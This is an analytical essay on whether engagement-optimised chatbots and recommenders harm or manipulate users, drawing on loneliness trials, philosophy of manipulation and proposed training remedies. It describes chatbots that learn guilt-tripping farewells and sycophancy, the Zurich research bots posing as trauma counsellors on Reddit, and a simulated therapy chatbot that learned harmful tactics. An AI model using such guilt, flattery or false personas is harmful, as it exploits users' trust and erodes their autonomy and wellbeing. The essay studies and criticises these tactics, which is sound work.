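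Several of the same researchers surveyed Character.AI users twice, about 12 months apart, for *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). At the second survey, those who used chatbots more intensely spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing. This fits the idea that chatbots displace human company, but the researchers measured all three at the same survey, so the result doesn't show which came first. Intensity of use at the first survey had no significant direct link with wellbeing a year later. Only 439 of the original 1,182 people answered the second survey, and those who dropped out may have fared differently.

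*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes another 12-month study, of adults in four English-speaking countries. The study found that lonely people may turn to chatbots for company, and that this may then make them lonelier.

### What happens when people stop

Randomly taking chatbots away from users gives better evidence of cause. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked more than 30 assistants to enforce this.

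Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, roughly enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 46th. This group also reported more in-person contact. They were still less lonely two weeks after the trial, although only 442 of the 625 participants answered the follow-up survey. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state or broader wellbeing.

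Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI. This suggests that a chatbot can reduce human contact simply by being useful, without flattering users or being designed to keep them talking. The effect was also no larger for people who used AI for longer each day, which doesn't fit the simple view that harm increases with time spent.

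Participants knew which group they were in, so some may have reported an improvement because they expected one. They also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people most attached to it.

### Evidence that chatbots help

Some randomised trials have found that chatbots reduce loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) describes an experiment in which people talked to a chatbot every day for a week. They felt less lonely after each session, and on most days they were less lonely than the control group. Loneliness fell in the control group too, so the change over the week overstates the chatbot's effect.

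*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week randomised trial of Flourish with students at several institutions. Loneliness fell in both groups, but faster among students given the app. Sense of belonging rose in the app group and stayed roughly flat in the control group. The analysis included everyone assigned to the app, however little they used it, so the result was not inflated by counting only keen users.

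These benefits are compatible with the results of the deactivation trial, because a chatbot can comfort someone for an evening and still replace conversations with people over several weeks. The chatbot's design probably also matters. In the audit, Flourish was the app that never tried to stop people leaving, so its results are weak evidence about companions that do.

### The comparison that is missing

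To find out whether tuning for engagement harms people, researchers would need to compare a tuned system with an otherwise identical one, assign people to them at random, and follow their welfare for weeks or months. Each of the chatbot studies described above lacks at least one of these. The farewell and sycophancy experiments compared different replies from similar chatbots, but mostly measured immediate reactions. The deactivation trial followed people's welfare, but compared having AI assistants with not having them.

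Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closest to answering this question in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model to make five versions, whose behaviour ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

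In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap was only four points, so short tests would overestimate how engaging people find a warm chatbot over a month. People also felt sadder when conversations with the warmer versions ended, a sign of attachment. This difference averaged about six points and grew over the month. The warmer versions also increased people's intention to seek AI companionship in future. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to users' psychological or social health.

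This is a warning sign, but it doesn't show that the warmer versions harmed people's health. The researchers also chose how warm each version would be, whereas a closed loop would settle on whatever users rewarded. Their results suggest that such a loop might stop at moderate warmth, which people found more appealing than extreme warmth.

Trials of this size would also miss rare, severe harms, such as the deaths alleged in lawsuits against chatbot companies. Even if ChatGPT had caused no crises among the 981 people in the OpenAI and MIT trial, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3% (3/981, the usual 95% upper limit when a trial records no cases), or about 300,000 people among 100 million similar users.

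Meta and Chai have both randomly assigned users to differently trained chatbots, but their published results don't cover whether the users became lonelier or happier. Companies could test this by adding a questionnaire to such experiments. About 1,600 responses per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in loneliness. In a test the size of Chai's, with 10,000 new users per group, about one in six would have to respond, and the company would also need to reach people who had stopped using the app.

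## Why might optimised influence be wrong when ordinary persuasion is not?

Optimised influence might be wrong because training a system on people's reactions reinforces whatever influences them, whether or not it gives them a good reason to act. Someone who persuades in the ordinary way offers reasons that the other person can weigh and reject. If that difference matters morally, a chatbot can wrong its users without doing any harm that a trial could measure.

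A hypothetical companion app learns how to reply when someone says goodbye, and is rewarded if the user sends another message. A few of the many replies it tries happen to say that the companion will be lonely. People who get these replies feel guilty and stay a little longer, so training makes such replies more common. Nobody at the company wrote them, asked for guilt or knows that the app relies on it. Real companion apps do send guilt-inducing farewells, though it isn't known whether they learned them this way.

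### What counts as manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A persuader appeals openly to someone's judgement, and a coercer leaves them only one acceptable option. In both cases the target knows how they are being influenced. Suppose a man loves martinis but shouldn't drink. Friends who parade martinis in front of him are tempting him, but he can see what they are doing. If other friends secretly agree to post articles about alcohol and weight gain where he will see them, they are manipulating him, even though he agrees that he should drink less.

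On this view, an open guilt trip isn't manipulation. Susser and colleagues discuss a real case similar to the companion's farewell: when Uber drivers tried to log off, the app asked whether they were sure and told them that demand was high. Susser and colleagues don't consider this manipulative, because the prompts were neither hidden nor closely targeted. They would worry if Uber secretly matched the prompts to the dates a driver's bills were due.

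In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulation can be completely open. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. Even if she knows exactly what he is doing, it still seems manipulative. Klenk also points out that if manipulation had to be hidden, it would stop being manipulation once the target noticed. A company could then claim to have solved the problem by teaching users to spot its tricks.

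Klenk thinks people manipulate when they choose a way of influencing someone without caring whether it reveals any reasons that person has to comply. He first called this carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he explains that he now calls it indifference, because "careless" suggested lazy people rather than clever schemers. The indifference is only to reasons, so parents who say whatever will get a small child to bed may care deeply about the child and still be manipulating her. Klenk suspects that this kind of manipulation is often fine.

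The companion's training fits this description well, since it rewards a guilt trip as much as a good reason if both work equally often. But almost any training on user reactions fits it too. A shopping assistant that describes products accurately only because accuracy sells would also count as manipulative. Klenk's view therefore gives a reason to worry about the method, but can't by itself separate the harmful results from the harmless ones.

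Other philosophers define manipulation by what it does to the target's reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains that hardly anything would count as manipulation if it had to bypass reasoning entirely, except subliminal advertising as people imagine it. But counting every influence that isn't rational would include dressing smartly for a job interview. A more promising definition is that manipulators put people in a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or an emotion that doesn't suit the situation.

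This last version explains the farewell best. If a goodbye doesn't hurt the companion, guilt about leaving is a mistake, even if the user recognises the guilt trip. A truthful reminder about an unfinished task might delay her just as long without causing a mistake. The account explains nagging less well, because nagging can wear people down without misleading them.

### Four tests for the farewell

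*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four features that definitions of manipulation depend on: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. It doesn't settle on one definition.

The app has an incentive to use guilt if guilt raises its reward during training, as it does here. A reward based on visits a month later might remove that incentive, because needy replies made people in the farewell experiments more inclined to quit. A chatbot can also use guilt without the incentive, since it can learn guilt trips from novels.

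Covertness is harder to judge. The user can read the plea, but she can't see that software kept it because it had delayed other people. Carroll and colleagues say it is unclear whether someone must be unaware of how the system decides, how it was trained, or that a system is operating at all. *Online Manipulation* suggests a workable answer, using graphic warnings on cigarette packets as an example. People can roughly guess why the warnings are there, so the influence isn't hidden, even if they know nothing about the psychology. If the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the warnings to get smokers to drink instead, that guess would be wrong and people would rightly feel manipulated. A user who thinks the plea simply expresses the companion's character has made a similar mistake. The definition used in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) also fits this case, since it describes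 an AI system covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them.

Whether the user is harmed depends on what would have happened otherwise. A plain farewell would have saved her a minute and spared her unwarranted guilt, but she might still be better off with this companion than with none.

Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation infringes people's autonomy, because they no longer make their decisions fully for themselves. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so critics need evidence that a technology reduces autonomy. Another objection, which doesn't depend on such evidence, is that manipulation treats a person as a device to operate. The philosopher Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal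 levers". Her description also fits training a system on people's reactions alone, where a reason counts only for its effect.

Intent is the most difficult test, because nobody chose to use guilt. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. One possible check is whether the system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. Suppose guilt started making people leave sooner. A chatbot that no longer learns would go on pleading, but continued training would replace the pleas with something else. By this check, the training loop aims to delay people even if the chatbot doesn't. Klenk uses a similar test in *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, where the influence must not be accidental but nobody needs to have intended it.

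The encyclopedia discusses nearly the same problem, in which an algorithm tries out versions of an app and keeps those that increase some behaviour. Philosophers could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or keep it and conclude that the algorithm doesn't manipulate anyone. They could also blame designers who didn't take enough care to avoid manipulation. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) compares this last approach to negligence, which depends on whether someone could have foreseen the harm.

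Negligence seems to describe the farewell case best. A company that rewards any reply that stops people leaving can foresee that some replies will be unpleasant, even if it doesn't foresee that they will make people feel guilty. If it keeps those replies after its staff have read them, it does so deliberately.

### What is new compared with advertising?

Critics accused advertisers of manipulation long before companies had learning algorithms. In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared the target of advertising to a man "assailed by demons" that made him want silk shirts and kitchenware. Others have replied that critics greatly overestimate what advertising can do. If most advertising is acceptable, anyone who objects to optimised systems needs to explain what makes them worse.

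The difference in scale is one of degree, since television advertisements already reached millions of people. If one guilt trip were acceptable, sending a million of them would usually be acceptable too. Elections are an exception, because shifts that hardly matter to any one voter can change the result.

Personalisation is also mostly a matter of degree, since good salespeople have always adapted to the customer. In the British experiments on political persuasion, tailoring arguments to each person added less than half a point out of 100. Personalisation is more troubling when it lets a system find the few people on whom a bad tactic works, as the simulated therapy chatbot did with 2% of its users. Personalisation also reduces outside scrutiny, because only one person sees a cruel reply in a private chat, whereas anyone can complain about a cruel television commercial. Carroll and colleagues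 cite Willis's warning that companies may generate too many personalised versions to monitor.

People also learn from their attempts to persuade. Advertisers test headlines, and door-to-door salesmen remember which pitches worked. Software learns from far more attempts and can change its approach within hours, so the difference in degree is large.

The lack of a human author is closer to being new. A salesman who discovers that guilt works still has to decide whether to use it, and a decent one may refuse. With the companion, nobody makes that decision. Sales scripts can also stay in use for years because they work, without anyone knowing why, but somebody has to say them to a customer. With Meta's advertising tool, people still make this kind of decision, because advertisers approve each text before it runs.

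A user may believe that an AI adviser is on her side, which she wouldn't believe of an advertisement, but people have long trusted human advisers in this way. Viewers can discount a commercial because they know it comes from the seller. They don't discount a doctor's advice in the same way, which is why it is worse for a doctor to take secret commissions than for a shoe shop to do so. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship. That would explain why a plea from an AI companion that poses as a friend seems worse than the same plea on a charity's poster. People may also fail to notice when their trust is misplaced. In an experiment by Sabour and colleagues, participants rated AI advisers as helpful even when the advisers were steering them towards worse options.

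The user's trust in an AI companion and the lack of a human author for its words each make the other more harmful. The user lowers her guard because she thinks the companion cares about her, but nobody at the company has decided that its words are suitable for someone who trusts it in this way.

### Do people come back because the product is useful?

Companies can reply that people return because they find the product useful. Nobody makes them open the app, and they know more about their own lives than the product's critics do. This reply relies on what economists call revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want. The idea is a useful check on paternalism, since critics may call a choice manipulated simply because they wouldn't have made it themselves.

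*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that wants only to make its users happy but fails to, because it judges their happiness by what they do. The paper illustrates the problem with a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest has eaten nearly all of them. The guest may be delighted, or may have been hoping that the host would take the chips away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably have been right that the guest wanted more.

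Each user in the model has a reflective side and an impulsive side. A post is worth *v* on average to the reflective side until the user has had enough, and nothing after that. Reading it costs *W*, the value of doing something else instead. After each post, there is a chance *q* that a user who hasn't yet had enough wants more. There is also a chance *p* that the post appeals to the impulsive side, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one, even if she has had enough. If visits are worth making, the average number of posts per visit is

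1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

where the second term counts posts read on impulse after the user has had enough. The average value of a visit to the reflective side is

(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *Wp*/(1 − *p*).

With *v* = 1.5, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, the model gives these results:

| Chance that a post triggers an impulse (*p*) | Posts per visit | Value of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
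| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 19, if the user came | −4 |

As *p* rises to 0.8, visits get 40% longer and lose 80% of their value. At 0.9, the reflective side expects a loss, so the user stops coming. A company that tracked the length of visits would see steady improvement until the user suddenly left. But longer visits can also be good for the user. If better choices of posts kept the user interested for 14 posts without any impulses, a visit would be worth 7. The company couldn't distinguish this visit from the 14-post visit worth 1 by counting posts.

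The model also supports part of the companies' defence. The reflective side decides whether to open the app, so a user who returns expects the visit to be worth something. But she returns whether a visit is worth 5 or only 1. Return visits can therefore show that an app is better than nothing, but not that optimisation improved it. If people also open the app on impulse, return visits are even weaker evidence of its value.

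Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective side's preferences as the person's real ones, which is open to question. For example, someone's reflective side might undervalue rest and regret a pleasant evening of videos. The farewell is a clearer case because the user has just said she wants to leave, and her next three messages are poor evidence that she has changed her mind.

### Which preferences should count?

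What a user wants on reflection can also change. Suppose she first wanted an occasional chat with a companion app, but after a year she wants to talk to it every evening and is glad that she does. She would have been horrified by this at the start. It isn't obvious whether to judge the app by her earlier preferences or her current ones.

Carroll and colleagues, who also model Bob and his conspiracy theories, give a more ordinary example. Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health, because that would leave her genuinely more satisfied than constant encouragement to eat well would.

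Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose evaluation counts, and find a serious flaw in each. If people's final preferences count, a system can gain approval by changing what people prefer. The researchers think standard training on human ratings resembles this rule, because people rate a reply after it has had a chance to influence them.

Using people's initial preferences can trap them, although it seems safer. A therapy chatbot that did this would keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought because the patient once endorsed them. Using initial preferences can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him to become a poet and remain one.

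A more cautious rule allows a policy only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as the system doing nothing. This avoids taking sides, but it often prevents the system from acting at all. It does so in Bob's case, because his views on conspiracy theories before and after his conversion conflict. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a perfect rule exists, but they remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without one.

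The same problem arose in practice when users campaigned to keep GPT-4o, because months of using the chatbot may have helped create their wish to keep it.

### Influence that people ask for

Helping someone stop smoking is an easier case, because a smoker who wants to quit usually still endorses that goal after she has quit. An app might try different messages and learn that one user smokes less when it mentions her daughter. As with the companion, software found a tactic that works through guilt, and nobody chose it.

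But this user asked for help to stop smoking, so she knows what the messages are for. Her guilt may also be appropriate if she promised her daughter she would quit. The encyclopedia notes that graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking aren't obviously manipulative, even if people learn nothing new from them. Carroll and colleagues argue that people can consent to influence, for example by asking a recommender to get them to learn more mathematics. A mathematics tutor is useful only if it can change what its students believe.

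Her consent to encouragement doesn't cover a false message that her doctor had found something on a scan. A good result also doesn't make every method equally acceptable. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who manipulates a friend to stop her going back to an abusive partner. This may be right overall, but an honest way of helping her would have been better. Similarly, if a plain reminder works as well as guilt, the app should send the reminder.

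### Consent to experiments

The smoker asked to be influenced, but she may not have agreed to take part in the experiments the app needs to learn what works.

In 2012 Facebook altered what more than 689,000 people saw in their feeds, without their knowledge, to find out whether this affected their emotions. The study, published in 2014, became notorious as the "emotional contagion" experiment. Even if every feed affects people's moods, since Facebook has to put something at the top, a deliberate influence needs a better defence than that some influence was inevitable. The encyclopedia answers a similar defence of "nudges", small changes in how choices are presented, with the example of a crowded train. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man to bump a rival for a job out of the door to make him late for his interview. The comparison is imperfect, because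 Facebook was trying to learn something, not to hurt anyone, but in both cases the influence is deliberate.

The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit involved more obvious deception. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers secretly used AI bots to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where users invite others to challenge their opinions. The bots posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the bots posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Some comments came from a model trained on earlier comments that users had credited with changing their minds.

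An ethics committee had reviewed the project, which the university described to Ho (2025) as research on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. The committee warned that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions weren't binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval but gave the lead researcher a warning. The researchers argued that their findings would help people defend themselves against AI manipulation, then decided not to publish them. The bioethicist Samia Hurst told Horizons, in *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), that researchers have to inform participants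 of even low risks.

But people may sometimes be too quick to object to experiments. Meyer and colleagues (2019) found that people often object to a test of two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. If a company may give all its chat app's users a plain farewell, or give them all one that mentions tomorrow's weather, it seems odd to forbid it from trying each on half of them. It would then have to guess which to use. Klenk cites the same research for a different point, that people dislike not being told how others treat them, even when they see evidence that they would benefit. If they object to the secrecy, telling them about the tests would answer part of the objection.

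The argument from Meyer and colleagues works only when both versions would be acceptable by themselves. It doesn't apply to the Zurich bots, because having every bot on the forum pose as a trauma counsellor would also be wrong. Facebook's experiment is harder to judge, since people might have accepted either version of the feed if they hadn't known the company was studying their moods.

When a system generates its own replies, nobody can check in advance that every version is acceptable. A user who ticks a box agreeing to "tests that improve the app" cannot know that, in one of them, a companion chatbot will tell her how lonely it will be when she leaves.

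## Can the objective be changed so that the loop serves users?

Companies can change what their systems optimise, and a few have done so with little lasting loss. The best-documented changes dealt with things that eventually put people off, such as trashy videos and too many advertisements, so fixing them also benefited the companies. It is harder to find an objective that protects people from something they like, such as a chatbot's praise for a poor business plan.

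### Asking users what they value

Instead of only counting clicks, a platform can ask a random sample of users questions such as "Was this post worth your time?" It then trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer and adds the prediction to the score that ranks the feed. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of staff at seven large platforms, five of which already used surveys of this kind. A small share of users produces most of the likes and comments, so random sampling helps by also reaching users who rarely do either.

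In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to this survey question to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this correlation.

Predictions of survey answers are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the model explains about 4% of the variation. It might improve the average feed but still often be wrong about what a particular person values. Answers also depend on the wording. People respond differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. On a five-point scale, they seldom choose anything below 4, so YouTube tried a scale that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

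The company also chooses what the survey asks. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. That may have been a sensible choice, but it means that a survey can make a decision staff had already made look like it came from users.

A survey straight after a chatbot's reply can reward flattery, much as a thumbs-up button does. People who got sycophantic advice about their quarrels rated it as better advice. An operator could instead ask a month later, when the user knows, for example, whether the bank rejected their business plan. But fewer people would answer, and someone whose judgement the chatbot had changed might still be pleased with bad advice.

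Platforms can also learn what people want on reflection by giving them settings, but on most platforms only a few percent of users use the ones that control ranking. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72% of people hid the "like" counts on posts when they had to switch this on themselves, while 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default. The default clearly had more effect than the option to change it, and it isn't obvious which percentage is closer to what people want.

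User complaints can be useful even when they are rare. When Facebook made its ranking account for clicks on the small X that dismisses a post, it found that the change raised "worth your time" survey scores by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10%.

### Waiting for the long-run effect

Cunningham and colleagues recount that YouTube once ranked trashy, tabloid-like videos lower. After three weeks people were watching 0.5% less, but by three months they were watching more than users who still had the old ranking. A company that judged the change on watch time alone after three weeks would have dropped it.

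Google found something similar with advertisements. Suppose that a page of search results carries four ads, each of which earns 1 cent. Adding a fifth ad raises the page's earnings from 4 cents to 5. But if people gradually learn to ignore ads, and the earnings per ad fall by a quarter, the page earns only 3.75 cents. If the earnings per ad had fallen by only 3% during a two-week test, the page would have earned 4.85 cents and the extra ad would have looked profitable.

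Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* how Google measured this kind of learning. One group of users saw a changed set of ads for about three months while another group saw the usual ones. Both groups then got identical pages, so any difference in how readily they clicked had to come from what they had seen before. To track the effect over time, the team also showed the changed ads to a new random group each day and compared that group with people who had been seeing the changed ads for weeks.

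Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that people's willingness to click on ads depended on the quality of the ads they had already seen or clicked. Google built users' predicted long-run response into its objective. It changed how it ranked ads in 2011 and later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. The company says that this was good for both users and its business.

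This is probably the best example of a large company correcting its own objective, but it would be hard to extend to a chatbot's farewells. The studies were slow, so the team had few to learn from. Its models could predict the effects of ad quality, but changes to the user interface were much harder to model, and a goodbye that hints at one more thing is more like an interface change. Google was also measuring people's willingness to click on ads, and clicks are what it sells. That willingness is a reasonable sign of whether ads annoy people, but it gives little evidence of whether they bought anything worth having.

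A cruder remedy is to drop engagement ranking, but this can make the content worse. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some people a roughly chronological feed for three months. Time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, while the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% and 20% respectively. The usual feeds had a smaller share of this content partly because they also ranked by quality.

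### Weights and floors

An operator with several goals usually adds them up with weights, as Meta did with hearts, helpfulness and safety. The weights determine how much of one goal can be traded for another. If accuracy has a weight of 0.7 and engagement 0.3, losing 10 points of accuracy raises the total score whenever engagement rises by more than about 23 points. With a hard floor on accuracy, the operator rejects any version that falls below it, however engaging it is.

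Suppose the chat app's staff have three versions to choose from, with both scores out of 100:

| Version | Accuracy | Engagement | Weighted sum | Accuracy of at least 90? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 50 | 81.5 | Yes |
| B | 85 | 80 | 83.5 | No |
| C | 91 | 60 | 81.7 | Yes |

B, the least accurate version, has the highest weighted sum. An operator that rules out any version scoring below 90 for accuracy and then takes the most engaging one left will pick C. Raising the weight on accuracy to 0.8 would make A win, with 86 points to B's 84. But a new version as inaccurate as B with an engagement score of 95 would get 87 and beat A.

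The floor isn't perfect either, because accuracy above 90 earns no credit. C therefore beats A, and over many releases accuracy may fall to 90.

The operator also has to measure accuracy, and a version below the floor can pass by chance. If a version is really 88% accurate and staff test it on 500 questions, it has about a 9% chance of scoring 90% or more. If they test ten such versions, each on new questions, the chance that at least one passes is about 60%. Requiring the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be at least 90% would reject nearly all such versions, but it would also reject some that are accurate enough.

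Guardrail metrics set a minimum standard when failing them blocks a release. Meta's 65% ceiling on win rates is a similar rule, as is OpenAI's promise that testers' concerns can now stop a launch despite good A/B results. Individual replies can also be filtered against a minimum standard, but in the simulated therapy conversations the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline replies that passed the filter.

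### Users whom the average hides

A floor on average accuracy can fail to protect a small group of vulnerable users. If a chatbot is 95% accurate with most people but only 20% accurate with the most gullible 2%, its overall accuracy is 93.5%, which could still meet the floor. The operator would need a separate floor for the vulnerable group, and a way to find out who is in it.

One approach is to identify users who may be at risk by what the system gives them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a proposed change to YouTube's recommender that would focus on the 5% of users who see the most "unhealthy" content, rather than on the average amount users see. This could help someone with an eating disorder who watches many diet videos, even if YouTube doesn't know about the disorder. A chatbot's operator could likewise check on the users who receive the most praise or send the most messages at night.

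Age is another way to separate users. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out principles for how ChatGPT should treat people aged 13 to 17. These principles help only if the system can identify teenage users.

Other harms are hard to see because each release adds so little. If 40 releases in a row each made users lonelier by 0.005 standard deviations, detecting the effect of one release would take about 630,000 survey responses per group, so practically no A/B test would find it. The combined effect would be 0.2 standard deviations, which would take only about 400 responses per group to detect.

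A long-term holdout group makes that comparison possible, because its members stay on the old version while everyone else gets the new ones. Collis writes in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook run thousands of A/B tests a day and keep holdout groups to measure their combined effect. The company still has to ask users about loneliness and leave some of them without improvements for a long time.

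In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare users of a ranking meant to promote "meaningful social interaction" with a holdout group that went without it for six months. It found no difference in general wellbeing. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes usually move broad wellbeing measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months. They warn against concluding that platforms have no effect on wellbeing, partly because people in a holdout group still have friends who use the new version. Narrower aims are easier to test. One platform's staff said they could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers, but found it quite difficult to raise general wellbeing.

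### Charging the system for changing people

With the remedies so far, the system can still increase its reward by changing its users. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* proposes forecasting, before a recommender is released, how it would change people's tastes, and lowering its reward for unwanted changes.

The method has two steps. A model learns from past logs to infer what each person likes and to predict how those tastes would develop under a new recommender. The new recommender then trains on simulated users, and its reward for each item they choose is the sum of three values:

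- how much they value the item with the tastes they have now
- how much they would have valued it with the tastes they started with
- how much they would have valued it with the tastes they would have developed under a baseline recommender, which shows items at random.

An item that appeals only to the changed person gets a high score on the current tastes and low scores on the others. In a simulation where the researchers knew everyone's true tastes, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning got these totals:

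| What the recommender was trained on | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Baseline tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| All three | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, users ended up choosing things their earlier selves would have valued at roughly nothing, whereas with it they chose things that both their earlier and later selves liked. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, which the paper describes as slight but most companies would find alarming. However, much of the lost engagement had come from shifting users' tastes. A recommender that looked only one step ahead, and had no penalty, scored 5.71.

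In practice, the company couldn't look up people's true tastes, so it would have to rely on the model's forecasts. When the researchers did this, the model predicted a combined score of 7.17 for the unpenalised recommender, more than double the true score of 3.36. It still correctly ranked the penalised recommender higher, so a forecast like this might help staff choose between two versions, but it would be risky to use it to declare one of them safe.

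### Removing the gain instead

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a different objective for systems that can influence "delicate" parts of the world, meaning parts that are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as a person's political views. During training, the reward is calculated as if the delicate part had followed a baseline course, whatever the system did, so the system can't earn reward by influencing it.

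Their example is an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but somebody is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes them into the river and collects the 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective values the short way as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing them and goes the long way round. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short way. It has no reason to help them out, even though it also had no reason to push them in.

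The same calculation works for the news app described earlier, which gained by making its reader angry. With a discount factor of 0.9, starting with a provocative article was worth 8.5 and showing only neutral ones 6.0. If the reward treats the reader as calm throughout, the provocative article still earns 0.4, but each later one earns only the usual 0.6. The provocative start is then worth only

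0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 5.8,

and the app shows the neutral articles.

But suppose calm readers find the provocative article slightly more gripping than a neutral one, so it earns 0.65. It is now worth 6.05, and the app shows it. The reader gets just as angry as before, although the app gains nothing from the anger.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They tried the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, where it slowed the drift in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy. Some drift remained because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat. A penalty on preference shifts could discourage such harmful side effects, since it applies whether or not the change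 helps the system meet its objective.

### What would the user have been like otherwise?

Both methods need a baseline for how people would have developed without the system's influence, and every candidate has problems. The simplest is to assume that they would have stayed the same, but then someone who discovers chess through the app and comes to love it would count as manipulated.

A random recommender allows people to change, but it isn't neutral. If most of the videos on a platform are angry, random videos will make people angry, and the method will count that change as natural. The penalty uses random recommendations to approximate how tastes would develop if people could see everything and choose freely, which can't be observed. It is unclear what the equivalent would be for a chatbot, since random replies would be gibberish.

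Farquhar and colleagues prefer to compare the system with a policy that the company already trusts. This makes sense if such a policy exists, but for a recommender it might be dull and unpopular, and someone would have to establish that it deserves the trust. They also show that experiments alone generally can't reveal the required effects over more than one step, so the company has to simulate what would have happened, using assumptions it can't fully test.

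Existing users pose a further difficulty, because an app may have shaped their "initial" tastes for years. For example, X users who switch off the algorithm may keep following accounts it led them to.

### Testing for manipulation

A company can also leave the objective unchanged and test the finished model. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a procedure in which participants first state their attitudes. Researchers then randomly assign them to a model that explicitly tries to steer them, a condition with less explicit steering, or a comparison group without AI, and measure their attitudes and behaviour afterwards. The company rightly measures both how often a model tries to manipulate and whether it succeeds, because a model that uses manipulative tactics more often doesn't necessarily change more minds.

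Google DeepMind (2025) also added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which defines capability levels at which a model may need extra safeguards. The new level covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts (quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The April 2026 version still treats manipulation as a misuse risk, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

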